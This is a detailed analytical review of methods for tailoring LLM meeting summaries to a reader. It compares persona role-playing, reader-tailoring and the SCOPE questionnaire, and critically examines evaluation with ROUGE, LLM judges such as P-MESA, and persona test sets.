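In a published example, GPT-4o answers as a graduate student from a research meeting. The response first describes the student as having a solid understanding of probabilistic models and working on a project to model human behaviour from various cues, with the goal of making the predictions more accurate. It then lists ten relevant facts with a reason for each. One fact is that a question about an admission fee suggests someone wants to enter a building, and the reason given is that this would help the student identify what people intend to do.

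The eighth question is meant to reduce confirmation bias by having the model argue against including facts. This helps reduce clutter but could make omissions worse. For the finance manager, the model could drop the batteries at this step. None of the questions is directly about whether the selection leaves out something the reader needs.

After answering, the model copies out the facts it has chosen and gives each a certainty score from 0 to 100. It keeps those scoring above 40 and sorts them from most to least certain. The prompt doesn't define certainty, but the score presumably reflects the model's confidence that the fact belongs in the selection.

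Unlike Grundy, which rated its beliefs about the user, SCOPE rates facts from the meeting. A score of 90 for the unit budget doesn't show whether the model chose that fact because the profile mentions budgets or because it assumed that finance managers worry about them. The written answers may give the reasons, but nothing links those reasons to a rating that a later step could use.

### Ranking, outlining and writing

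The model then ranks the selected facts using a new prompt. It gives each fact a score from 1 to 10 for general importance and another for how well it matches the reader, with an explanation. It is instructed to favour what other people said, because a reader who attended the meeting already knows their own contributions. This instruction makes little difference for someone who missed the meeting, like the finance manager.

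The model then builds an outline from the two scores, putting the most important information for the reader first, and uses the outline and the facts to write a summary of 150 to 200 words. Finally, a checking prompt marks the summary out of 100, with 40 points for fit with the reader, 30 for organisation, 20 for accuracy and 10 for format. The comments from this check can go back to the writing step for a revision.

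Kirstein and colleagues describe the nine answers as a working memory that the model can reuse. But the published prompts for ranking, outlining, writing and checking have no placeholder for those answers. Most of them include the original profile again, along with the facts or the outline. With these prompts, the answers seem to affect the summary only through the facts the model selected. If the model worked out in answer 6 that a term needed explaining, it would have to work this out again when writing the summary.

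In a shorter version, the model receives the transcript and the profile, then answers the same questions and writes the summary in a single response. The answers are still in the model's context when it writes the summary. However, this version has no separate fact extraction, so the model has only a transcript to read, even though question 4 refers to "each fact".

SCOPE adds about 6,300 tokens and 13 seconds to FRAME, which already takes nearly four minutes per meeting. A single prompt takes about five seconds.

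### The summary for Grad A

The three example summaries for Grad A cover a meeting this graduate student attended. The group was designing a belief net, a network that combines uncertain evidence to decide, for example, whether somebody wants to visit a place. The questionnaire answers above list different facts, so they probably belong to another run.

The SCOPE summary reports that Professor B wanted to map which factors influence which decisions, starting with decisions about paths. It adds that this "aligns with Grad A's interest in logical structures and decision-making processes". It then describes the nodes the network needs and the plan to finish the basic design before working out the calculations.

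Four of the SCOPE summary's seven sentences mention Grad A, and about a quarter of the text explains why the content suits this reader. Kirstein and colleagues regard these remarks as a strength because they connect the meeting to the reader's interests. But Grad A presumably knows their own interests already, and the summary could have used that space to cover more of the meeting. The other two summaries mention a proposal to combine several inputs by weighted averages or a mixture of experts, a method that gives more influence to whichever source is more reliable in a given situation. The SCOPE summary omits this proposal, although it looks useful to someone interested in how decisions work.

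The reader-tailored summary reports what Grad A said at the meeting, despite an instruction to emphasise what other people said. The SCOPE summary avoids this. Both summaries mention logical structure, reliability and detailed analysis, so these interests probably come from the profile in both prompts rather than from SCOPE.

### Role-playing and guesswork inside SCOPE

SCOPE still uses role-playing but adds explicit reasoning to it. Its main prompt tells the model to "embody the following persona" and forbids it to mention that it is playing a role, and the questions address the model as "you". A model with a stereotyped idea of finance managers can write that idea down in answer 3 and then use it to choose facts.

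According to Kirstein and colleagues, the planning questions give the model specific criteria instead of generic role stereotypes. Whether they do depends on how much the profile contains. A profile that reads "finance manager" doesn't name a current project, but the prompt requires the model to address every question and to assume nothing beyond the transcript. The transcript may contain nothing about a reader who wasn't present. In that case, the model can follow both instructions only by answering that the information is unavailable, which the prompt doesn't suggest.

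Facts in the prompt are another possible source of guesses. The graduate student's supposed project is to model human behaviour from cues and variables, which is also the subject of the facts from the meeting, so the model could have inferred the project from them. If it did, the reasoning was circular, because the model used the meeting to infer the student's interests and then used those interests to treat the meeting as relevant. The example doesn't include the student's profile, so it doesn't settle whether the project was a guess.

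No later step would catch such a mistake. The fact check happens before the questionnaire and compares facts with the transcript. The final check compares the summary with the profile, the outline and the facts, but doesn't receive the nine answers. A simple check could use a second prompt to find the words in the profile that support each answer, and mark the answer as unknown if there are none.

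### Does splitting the task help?

Kirstein and colleagues tested FRAME's separation of steps by merging some of them. An LLM judge scored the summaries for errors, where a higher score is worse. Omission rose from 1 to 4 in all three merged versions. Hallucination rose from 1 to 5 when one prompt extracted and scored the facts, and to 4.5 when one prompt scored the facts and planned the outline.

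They conclude that a model can't establish reliable facts and evaluate them at the same time. By that explanation, the version that used a single prompt for everything should have been among the worst, but hallucination rose only to 2. The results support keeping the steps separate but don't show why this helps. They also concern only FRAME's stages, not the nine questions that SCOPE adds.

Zhang and colleagues divide personalisation into three stages for assistants that learn about users from past conversations. The first stage extracts attributes of the user, the second picks the ones that should affect the answer to a new question, and the third writes the answer. The second stage selects from the profile itself, a step that SCOPE doesn't have. SCOPE takes the whole profile as given and selects facts from a document.

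To test this stage, Zhang and colleagues paired attributes of real users with 41 requests. Three people and five language models then judged 3,969 combinations, marking an attribute as relevant if it should change the response in any way. Each person marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with each other more than the people did (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.60, against 0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Checking one model's choices with another would therefore overstate how well those choices match human judgment.

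Searching for attributes that resemble the request worked even less well than asking a model. Training helped more. Reinforcement learning on human judgements raised the share of attributes selected by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that most annotators considered relevant from 27% to 61%. In one case, the untrained model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, but the trained model rejected it because a basic definition shouldn't change.

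The trained model also found only 67% of the attributes that annotators considered relevant, down from 94%. Whether this is a good trade depends on the request, since an unnecessary mention of creativity is only annoying, while a missed allergy could be dangerous. The annotators were judging relevance on behalf of other people, who might have chosen differently.

Separating attribute selection from writing makes it easier to find where a system fails. When Zhang and colleagues gave models only the attributes that people had selected, 54.6% of the personalised answers were still no better than general ones. Better selection can't fix those answers, because the problem arose when the models wrote them.

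### Sorting memories by subject

A system can also separate pieces of user information before they reach the model. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues reorganised the notes in an assistant's memory without changing their content. They compared a flat list with three alternatives: fixed subject areas, subject areas that vary with the memories, and a two-level tree.

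The test used PersistBench, which includes cases where a model brings a personal detail into an unrelated conversation. For example, it might mention the user's health in a cover letter. Grouping user details into fixed subject areas reduced this leakage in six of seven models. Variable areas reduced it in all seven, by about 8% on average compared with the flat list, and the models still personalised answers when appropriate.

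An 8% reduction leaves most of the problem in place. One likely reason is that headings only show where a note belongs, and the model still has to decide whether to use it. But reorganising notes requires no training, and Hannoon and colleagues found that it could add to the benefit of some prompts that warn against misusing memory. Claude's memory has a broadly similar layout, with a short file for each topic, but this doesn't show that it leaks less.

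Sorting by subject area can also separate related details. In the finance manager's summary, for example, if "batteries" goes under engineering and "unit cost" under finance, a system that looks only under finance will miss the connection between them.

### When nothing in the profile matches

Grundy's entries, SCOPE's answers and sorted notes are all text that a person can read. A learned vector isn't, and Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *CURP*, give an example of what can go wrong with one. (This is not the team behind PRISK.)

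CURP converts each item in a user's history, such as a tweet or a film description, into a combination of four codes. It then builds two kinds of representation from the codes. The stable one summarises the whole history, and the dynamic one gives more weight to items that resemble the current request. Both go into the model's input ahead of the request.

In the example, the model had to paraphrase a tweet in the style of a user who had never written anything similar. With only the dynamic representation, it produced a list of invented Twitter handles, beginning "@jessicajayy @michelle_1986". PPlug, another method that weights a user's history by its similarity to the request, failed in the same way. Methods that put old tweets into the prompt as text produced a normal paraphrase, apparently because the model could ignore tweets that didn't help.

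Wang and colleagues blame the injected vector, which they think activated a habit of mentioning other users. They call the failure intrinsic to this way of supplying a profile. Yet CURP's stable representation is also a vector, and with that alone the paraphrase was fine. A more specific explanation is that the weighting has no way to express that nothing matches. PPlug turns similarity scores into weights with the softmax function,

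wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ is the similarity between item j and the request, and the sum covers all the items. The weights always add up to 1. If a user has ten old tweets and all are equally irrelevant, each still gets a weight of 0.1, and the model receives a full-strength vector made of irrelevant material. CURP's dynamic representation uses attention, which normally applies the same function.

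The example doesn't show how often this happens, because it is one of six cases the researchers selected. They also contradict themselves about the complete CURP system, which combines both representations. In the main discussion and the results table, CURP produces a coherent paraphrase, but a note below the table lists it among the systems that invented handles.

CURP's codes are somewhat easier to interpret than an ordinary vector. For instance, news items about Donald Trump's travel ban share two of their four codes. But the codes mostly describe the items in a user's history, not what the user thought of them. A film got the same codes when one user tagged it as "dystopia" and another tagged it as "thought-provoking". A user who inspected the codes could recognise the film but couldn't correct a wrong conclusion about their taste.

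### Asking the user

The most direct way to avoid a wrong guess is to ask the user. Asking the finance manager one question, whether they need to approve the unit cost, could replace several answers that SCOPE has the model make up.

Rich used stereotypes because she saw problems with asking users to describe themselves. A system might need to ask a great many questions to learn enough, and some people prefer not to answer. People also can't always describe themselves accurately. Rich cites experiments in which people were poor at explaining their own thinking, and others in which they described themselves by whatever set them apart from the group they were in.

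Grundy's conversation with John Greene suggests a compromise. The program began with an open request for a few descriptive words, recommended a book, and asked specific questions only when the recommendation failed. Greene might not have thought to mention that religious themes bored him, but he could easily answer when Grundy asked. Rich's experiment didn't measure how much these questions contributed, and the method works only if the user notices that something is wrong. Greene could reject a book from its description, but a manager who missed a meeting can't tell from the summary that it has left out the batteries.

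For summaries, it makes more sense to ask the reader questions beforehand, and to ask about their goals instead of the content. The manager doesn't know what the meeting covered, but does know whether they have to approve the budget or only report it. SCOPE's ninth question already makes the model list the topics it was unsure about, and that list could help to choose what to ask. The published version doesn't ask the reader about those topics.

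The system could also store the answers for next time. Zhang and colleagues argue that users should control what a system remembers, when it uses that information and how the information affects responses. With a record like Grundy's, the manager could see the entry "worried about overspending", find that the system inferred it only from their job title, and delete it.

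## How reader fit is scored, criterion by criterion

Comparing SCOPE with a plain prompt requires a score for how well a summary suits one particular reader. The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. If P is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary, then

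ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "The team chose a regular chip for reliability." The sentence "The team chose a regular chip for savings" gives the wrong reason, but it shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so P and R are both 7/8 and the score is 0.88. "Reliability decided the choice of a standard chip" gives the right reason but scores only 0.50, because it shares four of its eight words.

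### What word overlap leaves out

The score also doesn't depend on who the reader is. If the engineer and the finance manager received each other's summaries, both summaries would keep their scores. A separate reference for each reader would help, but someone would have to write it, and another good summary for the same reader could use different words and even different facts.

ROUGE can rank systems differently from other measures of quality even when the summaries are for a general audience. On QMSum, Kirstein and colleagues' FRAME system scored 22.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while GPT-4o with a single prompt scored 37.7. But an LLM judge gave FRAME's summaries a median of 1 for both hallucination and omission, compared with 3 for both with the single prompt, where lower is better. FRAME checks its own drafts for similar faults, which may have improved its scores from this judge.

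Overlap makes more sense when the reference is something the user wrote. In LaMP, a common benchmark for personalised writing, a model writes a headline, a paper title or a tweet in a user's style, and ROUGE measures its overlap with the user's own version. This tests how well the model imitates an author. But the finance manager needs a text to read, and nothing the manager has written shows what it should contain.

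Even on LaMP, the measures can give opposite results. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares GLASS, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to match a user's style, with other systems, including one that puts examples of the user's past work in the prompt. For paper titles, adding these examples cut ROUGE-1 from 0.443 to 0.227 but raised an LLM judge's score from 1.13 to 1.47 out of 5. The judge's criteria cover style, preferences, choice of content and distinctiveness, but not whether the title describes the paper accurately, so the titles may have become more like the user's while fitting the paper less well.

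### From nine criteria to seven

Kirstein and colleagues developed P-MESA to score personalised meeting summaries without a reference text. They began with 50 papers on personalisation from 2018 to 2024, kept 36 after screening, and grouped the desirable qualities described in those papers into nine candidate criteria: factual accuracy, completeness, relevance, alignment with the reader's objectives, prioritisation, suitability for the reader's knowledge, context, personal preferences and practical usefulness.

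Three annotators then tried out the criteria on 48 summaries, each written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro for a different reader profile. Half came from reader-tailoring and half from role-playing. Two annotators rated each summary, and the group met daily to discuss unclear definitions, overlaps and gaps.

The researchers made two changes as a result. They dropped personal preferences, which concerned style and format, because the meeting datasets contained too little information about them. They also merged objectives and practical usefulness into one criterion, goal alignment. The table shows how the seven remaining criteria apply to the finance manager's summary.

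| Criterion | What the judge checks | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Every claim agrees with the transcript | The team chose the regular chip to save money |
| Completeness | The summary has all the critical information this reader needs | The unit budget is missing |
| Relevance | The content concerns the reader's role and needs | Two sentences describe the scroll wheel |
| Goal alignment | The summary addresses the reader's main objectives | Design choices appear without their effect on cost |
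| Priority structuring | The most urgent points come first or stand out | The unit budget comes last |
| Knowledge-level fit | The detail and vocabulary suit the reader's expertise | Unexplained terms from chip design |
| Contextual framing | The reader gets the background needed to follow the summary | "The screen decision stands", with no account of that decision |

These criteria overlap. A missing budget is a completeness error, but a judge could reasonably count it against goal alignment and priority structuring too. A method that beats another on five criteria may therefore be better in only one way.

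### How the judge reaches a score

The judge, GPT-4o, receives the reader's profile, lists possible errors, and turns their severity ratings into a score for each criterion. Scores run from 0 for no error to 5 for the greatest harm, although parts of the paper give the scale as 1 to 5.

Suppose the manager's summary opens with the scroll wheel and mentions the budget in its last sentence. The judge might list the late mention of the budget as a priority problem and rate it 3, because the manager may stop reading before the end. It might list the scroll wheel as a relevance problem and rate it 1, because the manager can easily skip a sentence. Anyone who doubts the score can check the listed errors.

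Completeness is the hardest criterion to judge this way because it depends on what the reader needed. Its definition gives budgets, deadlines and constraints as examples of key information, so the judge would probably flag a missing budget. If the profile contains only "finance manager", the judge has to infer the manager's other needs, just as the model that wrote the summary did. Both could dismiss the rechargeable batteries as an engineering detail.

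### Agreement with human raters

Kirstein and colleagues tested the judge on a second set of 48 summaries from different meetings. Six annotators trained for a week, then rated each summary. The first comparison was whether the judge found errors where the annotators did, with any score of 1 or more counting as an error. They used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

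TP is the number of errors the judge found, FN the number it missed, TN the number of error-free cases it passed, and FP the number of false alarms.

Suppose the annotators find a relevance error in 40 of the 48 summaries. The judge flags 36 of these 40, and also flags four of the eight good summaries, so it is right about 40 of the 48, or 83%. A useless judge that flagged every summary would also be right about 40. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on the flawed summaries and its accuracy on the good ones, so the first judge gets ½ · (36/40 + 4/8) = 70% and the useless one gets ½ · (40/40 + 0/8) = 50%.

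Cohen's kappa also corrects for easy agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the annotators and the first judge each flag 40 summaries, so pₑ = (40/48)² + (8/48)² = 0.72, and κ is (0.83 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.40.

For severity, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the annotators rank the summaries in the same order. The published results follow.

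| Column in the results | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 91.7% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 93.3% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Goal alignment | 92.7% | 3.1% | 10.3% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Prioritisation | 90.2% | 8.9% | 10.7% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Personal preferences | 89.4% | 9.5% | 11.8% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
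| Knowledge-level fit | 90.0% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Contextual framing | 89.1% | 8.7% | 13.1% | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The agreement is high, but the table includes personal preferences, which the researchers had already dropped, and leaves out completeness. The column may be mislabeled. If it isn't, there is no published evidence that the judge can detect missing information, the main risk when a profile guides content selection.

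The text also gives kappa as 0.74 or higher, but it is 0.62 for knowledge-level fit. With both error rates at about 11%, the judge and the annotators agree on 89% of cases, however common the errors are. Kappa can then be as low as 0.62 only if errors occur in about 87% or about 13% of cases. Either way, the less common outcome would cover roughly six summaries, too few for a precise estimate.

Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. Balanced accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. This holds for four of the seven columns, but relevance should be 91.8%, goal alignment 93.3% and knowledge-level fit about 89.0%. The paper gives overall averages of 92.2% for balanced accuracy and 0.81 for kappa, but the columns average 90.9% and 0.76. The introduction mentions 50 summaries instead of 48. These discrepancies are too small to turn a good result into a bad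 one, but they make small differences between criteria hard to trust.

A rank correlation of 0.76 supports using the judge to tell clearly better summaries from clearly worse ones, but it gives weaker support for treating a half-point gap as meaningful. It also can't show whether the judge is uniformly harsh or lenient, because a judge that scored every summary exactly one point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

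The validation set had the same make-up as the first one, so all its summaries came from reader-tailoring or role-playing and none from SCOPE, whose summary for Grad A repeatedly explains why the content suits the reader. A judge could mistake such remarks for evidence of a good fit, and this validation would not reveal that error. The annotators were people in their twenties judging on behalf of 48 other people, the intended readers, so agreement with them shows that the judge's scores match outsiders' views of what each reader needs.

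### Claims about the reader

The factuality criterion can't separate claims about the reader that the profile supports from claims that it doesn't. Suppose the finance manager's summary begins "Since you are worried about overspending", but the profile contains only a job title. A strict judge might mark this down because the transcript doesn't mention the worry. By the same reasoning, it would have to mark down "As the finance manager, you...", which the profile supports but the transcript doesn't.

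The other criteria could make this worse. For goal alignment, the judge considers whether the summary addresses the reader's "stated or implicit goals", so a judge that shares the stereotype could treat avoiding overspending as an implicit goal and score the summary higher for mentioning it. None of the nine original candidate criteria covered claims about the reader, and the annotation study didn't identify any missing criteria.

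Different failures need different evidence, so no single test can find them all.

| Failure | What the tester needs | Test that can detect it | Coverage in P-MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts or options are missing | A list of what this reader could use | Useful-item recall, as in PRISK | Completeness, if the judge recognises the need |
| Personal details appear where they don't matter | The question and the profile | PRISK's score for irrelevant details; OP-Bench | Relevance, in part |
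| Claims about the reader lack support | Everything the reader has revealed | Over-inference rate, as in MirageBench | No direct criterion |
| An invented trait affects only the selection | Answers for profiles that differ in one attribute | Comparison of the selected facts | Only if the judge notices an omission |
| The profile causes a false claim about the world | The correct answer and the answer without the profile | Paired test for personalisation-induced hallucination | Factuality finds the error but not its cause |
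| The model agrees when it should object | A claim labelled in advance as needing correction | Test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues | No direct criterion |
| The profile is out of date | The reader's current situation | Asking the reader | None |
| The text is too hard or too simple | The reader's expertise | Rating by the reader or a judge | Knowledge-level fit |

The third row would be easy to add to P-MESA, because its judge already has the profile. The judge could list each claim about the reader and look for words in the profile that support it, much as MirageBench's judge does with a user's three statements. For Grad A's SCOPE summary, the judge would check four of the seven sentences.

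Such a check would be only as accurate as the profile. If a model inferred the profile and wrongly included a worry about overspending, the claim about that worry would pass.

### Rubrics that reward using the profile

P-MESA gives no credit for mentioning the reader, so a summary that never refers to the finance manager could get a perfect score on all seven criteria. In other rubrics, visible use of the profile is the goal.

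*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to grade personalised text from 1 to 5. The judge sees the user's profile and a reference answer that counts as a 5. A text with "no meaningful use of user details" gets a 1, one that uses a few relevant details gets a 3, and one that "seamlessly weaves in key profile details" gets a 5.

Under this rubric, a clear and correct answer to the retired police officer's question about how GDP differs from GNP fits the description of a 1 if it doesn't mention police work. The answer that compared GDP with crime statistics would probably score higher, although that comparison counts as a fault in PRISK. Tuning an assistant to score well on such a rubric would train it to bring up personal details.

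Song and colleagues applied the rubric to headlines, paper titles and tweets meant to sound like a particular user, not to questions like this. Generic writing is a real weakness in those tasks. The rubric also calls for relevance and accuracy, and the judge can see from the reference answer that few details are needed. But parts of the rubric suit a chat assistant better than these writing tasks. For example, the top score requires an "empathetic" tone, which is odd for the title of a scientific paper.

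The scores may also measure something other than resemblance to the user. For paper titles, CARD's output scored 10.5% higher than the reference title, which the user had written. Song and colleagues suggest that people's judgments of personalisation are subjective and may favour a style that seems to match the user. A text can look more typical of someone than their own writing does, and a stereotype could produce the same effect.

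Chen and colleagues also mark down generic text in their evaluation of GLASS, using a criterion for how distinct the text is from text that could be for anyone. A rubric for assistants would first need to determine, as in RPEval, whether the answer should depend on the user at all. A good general answer would then get full marks when the profile should be ignored.

### Judges that are given a profile

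A judge needs information about the reader to assess reader fit, but it may not use that information well. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether models could predict people's preferences from short personas. The models' agreement with the people's own choices was low and inconsistent, and the paper found that the personas often contained too little information to predict a preference. When the models could state how certain they were, agreement rose above 80% for confident judgments on two-way choices. A judge that can report uncertainty is therefore more useful than one that must always give a score, at least if the tester is willing to leave some cases undecided.

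Newer results show how much of a personalisation score can come from something other than the individual. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind GLASS, present a method called LatentPersonal in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*. It turns a few of a user's past interactions into a short vector that adjusts the model's answers. To test whether the vector captured the individual, they answered the same users' questions with other people's vectors, an average vector, and a separately trained model that received no information about individual users.

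Given the right user's history and a reference answer, GPT-4.1-mini then scored how well each answer's content suited that user, from 1 to 10. The ranges cover vectors based on one to eight interactions.

| Information behind the answer | Judge's score for content | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right user's vector | 5.92–6.24 | 0.416 |
| An average vector | 5.62–5.69 | 0.379–0.385 |
| Other users' vectors | 5.42–5.54 | 0.308–0.337 |
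| Shared training, no individual information | 5.38 | 0.371 |

The judge scored answers based on the right user higher, but only by 0.4 to 0.8 points. It scored answers based on the wrong user about the same as answers with no individual information. ROUGE-1, which here compares each answer with one meant for the right user, fell much further than the judge's score when the vector belonged to someone else.

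Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores stay fairly high because the wrong person's answer can still follow patterns of personalisation that many users share. Their figures support this. The model scored 3.57 before this training, and shared training alone raised the score to 5.38. That gain of 1.81 points is about two-thirds to three-quarters of the total gain with the right user's vector, so most of the improvement in the "content personalisation" score didn't depend on who the user was.

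The judge's instructions may have contributed, because they give the same lowest score to generic answers and to answers that conflict with the user's preferences. The finance manager can use a generic summary, but a summary that suits the engineer may leave out the budget.

A tester could apply the same idea directly to a judge by keeping the summary fixed and changing the profile. If S(y, u) is the P-MESA score for summary y and reader u, and u′ is another reader, then

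fit difference = S(y, u′) − S(y, u).

Because lower scores are better, a well-fitted summary should have a positive difference. If the manager's summary scores 2 for goal alignment with the manager's profile and 4 with the engineer's, the difference is 2. If it scores 2 with both, the judge may be rewarding a well-written summary that would suit almost anyone. Both readers need to know about the LCD screen, so some overlap is legitimate. The test therefore works best with readers whose needs clearly differ.

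Human ratings remain a useful check, even though outside raters have to guess what the reader needs. In Song and colleagues' tests, people and the LLM judge, GPT-5.2, both preferred personalised text to general text but disagreed about how much better it was, so the judge was more reliable for the direction of an improvement than for its size. For paper titles, training a model on groups of similar users raised the judge's score by 50.0% and the human score by 94.4%. For headlines, the gains were much closer, at 66.7% and 72.7%.

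Zhang and colleagues found that models considered two to three times as many user attributes relevant to a request as people did. A judge given a long profile may have the same tendency, and would then penalise an answer for leaving out details that the user never wanted.

### Whose profiles are in the test?

A judge that is accurate for every profile in a test could still be unreliable for the people who use the product if those profiles don't represent them. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that used synthetic personas with language models. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population, and only 8% focused on an occupational group, the category that would include finance managers.

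In 65% of the studies, the main text didn't discuss whether the personas were representative. Gender was an attribute in 25 studies and age in 19, but disability and economic status were in only five each. A test that leaves out economic status can't show whether a model omits ambitious options for poorer users, however good its scoring is.

Batzner and colleagues also judged that 60% of the studies used entirely artificial interactions. A typical prompt describes someone's political views in a sentence that no real user would write. An assistant more often works from scattered remarks, old requests and notes that may be out of date. A judge that does well with a tidy profile may do worse with these.

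The review covers only papers that appeared at major AI and language-processing conferences and have "persona" in the title or abstract. A paper that doesn't discuss representativeness may also still use a representative set of personas. But the choice of personas can change a result even when the model and the judge stay the same. For example, MirageBench's average over-inference rate depends partly on how many stereotypical and counter-stereotypical personas it includes.

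Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers define the task and the target population before writing personas, and base the personas on real data where possible. For meeting summaries, this could mean asking finance managers who missed a meeting what they later needed to know. Their answers would also give a judge of completeness better evidence of what such readers need than a job title does.

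## How persona injection compares with structured user modelling

SCOPE's nine questions produced better summaries than either form of persona injection when Kirstein and colleagues compared them directly. They compared the methods with a single prompt per summary, inside their full FRAME system, and with human raters. SCOPE's advantage was much smaller when the role-playing summaries also started from extracted facts, and it mostly disappeared on one of the two datasets.

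### One model, three prompts

In the simplest comparison, GPT-4o received the transcript and the reader profile and wrote the summary in one response. The prompt used reader-tailoring, role-playing or the shorter version of SCOPE. GPT-4o also judged the results. The table shows the median error score for each criterion, from 0 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Criterion | Reader-tailoring | Role-playing | SCOPE |
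|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Completeness | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Factuality | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Knowledge-level fit | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Priority structuring | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contextual framing | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

SCOPE has the best median, or ties for it, on every criterion. Its medians add up to 19, compared with 24 for each of the other two methods. The criteria overlap, so these totals are only a rough guide, but they suggest that reader-tailoring and role-playing are about equally bad in different ways.

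Kirstein and colleagues don't give the number of summaries behind these medians, and it may be very small. Several of the standard deviations are exactly what three whole-number scores would produce. On the separate hallucination scale, for example, reader-tailoring has a median of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.52, which fits scores of 0, 3 and 5. Other medians, such as 2.5, require an even number of whole-number scores, so the sample size may have varied. If the samples were this small, one unusual meeting could account for a half-point difference.

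SCOPE also lets the model reason at greater length. In the full system, the SCOPE step generates about 3,200 tokens, some of them copied facts, while an ordinary single-prompt summary is 233 tokens long. A role-playing prompt with an equally long reasoning step, but without the nine questions, might have closed part of the gap.

### Why role-playing was more complete but less accurate

Role-playing did better than reader-tailoring on completeness (4 against 5) but much worse on factuality (4 against 2). Length may be one reason, since a longer summary has room for more facts and more mistakes. Both prompts set a limit of 200 words, but in the published example for Grad A, the role-played summary has about 220 words and the reader-tailored one about 180. The SCOPE summary has only about 140. The role-played summary also names colleagues and their tasks, while the reader-tailored one includes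 vague phrases such as "the challenge of capturing nuanced decision-making criteria", which are hard to get wrong.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The role-playing prompt tells the model to add background at the persona's technical level. Neither of the other two prompts does, although SCOPE has the model identify what needs more context. Both scored 2 on factuality. The judge checks each claim against the transcript, so it can count background as a factual error, even if it is true, when the transcript doesn't include it. The instruction to add background could also explain why role-playing did better than reader-tailoring on contextual framing.

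Taking on a role might also lead a model to mix the reader's supposed views with what people said in the meeting. But SCOPE also prompts the model to summarise from the persona's perspective, so the role alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. A direct test would change only the instruction to write as the reader, then compare the number of claims in each summary and the share that the transcript doesn't support.

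The difference in factuality may also be smaller than it looks. In the larger comparison below, role-playing with a single GPT-4o prompt had a median factuality score of 3 instead of 4, and its medians on the other six criteria were the same.

### When both methods start from facts

The larger comparison used 50 meetings from QMSum and 50 from FAME, a collection of synthetic meetings between language models playing the participants. GPT-4o role-played the reader either in a single prompt or inside FRAME, which extracts and ranks facts before writing. A third version added SCOPE to FRAME. Kirstein and colleagues did not test reader-tailoring inside FRAME.

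| Criterion | QMSum: single prompt | QMSum: FRAME, role-playing | QMSum: FRAME, SCOPE | FAME: single prompt | FAME: FRAME, role-playing | FAME: FRAME, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Completeness | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Factuality | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge-level fit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Priority structuring | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
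| Contextual framing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Moving role-playing into FRAME lowers the sum of the medians by 7 points on QMSum and 6 on FAME. Adding SCOPE lowers it by another 4 points on FAME but doesn't change it on QMSum. By this rough count, FRAME accounts for 13 of the 17 points, or about three-quarters of the total reduction.

FRAME also plans an outline and checks the draft, so extracting facts may not explain all of its benefit. But the quality of the facts matters. In a test on general summaries, Kirstein and colleagues replaced the extracted facts with ones that lacked context from elsewhere in the meeting. The median hallucination score rose from 1 to 4.5, and the median omission score from 1 to 4. These changes are larger than any difference between SCOPE and role-playing within FRAME.

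According to the paper's text, adding SCOPE to FRAME improved all seven criteria, but in the table only goal alignment improved on both datasets. On QMSum, five criteria stayed the same and priority structuring got worse, from 3 to 4. On FAME, four criteria improved and three stayed the same. According to the conclusion, SCOPE also improved relevance from 3 to 1, but that compares the whole system with a single role-playing prompt. On QMSum, FRAME with role-playing already scored 1.

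Medians of whole-number scores are a crude measure for differences this small. Suppose 26 of 50 summaries score 3 for priority structuring and 24 score 4, so the median is 3. If two summaries move from 3 to 4, the median rises to 4, although the other 48 haven't changed. A median can also stay the same while many summaries improve. The worse result on QMSum may therefore mean little, particularly as FAME showed the opposite change, but some of the improvements could be equally fragile.

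SCOPE looks better on a second set of scores, which measures general quality. Its median hallucination score was 2 on QMSum and 1 on FAME, compared with 3 and 2 for role-playing inside FRAME. The factuality score in the table above was 2 for both methods on both datasets. Both scores are supposed to reflect claims that the meeting doesn't support, so it is unclear why only the hallucination score differed.

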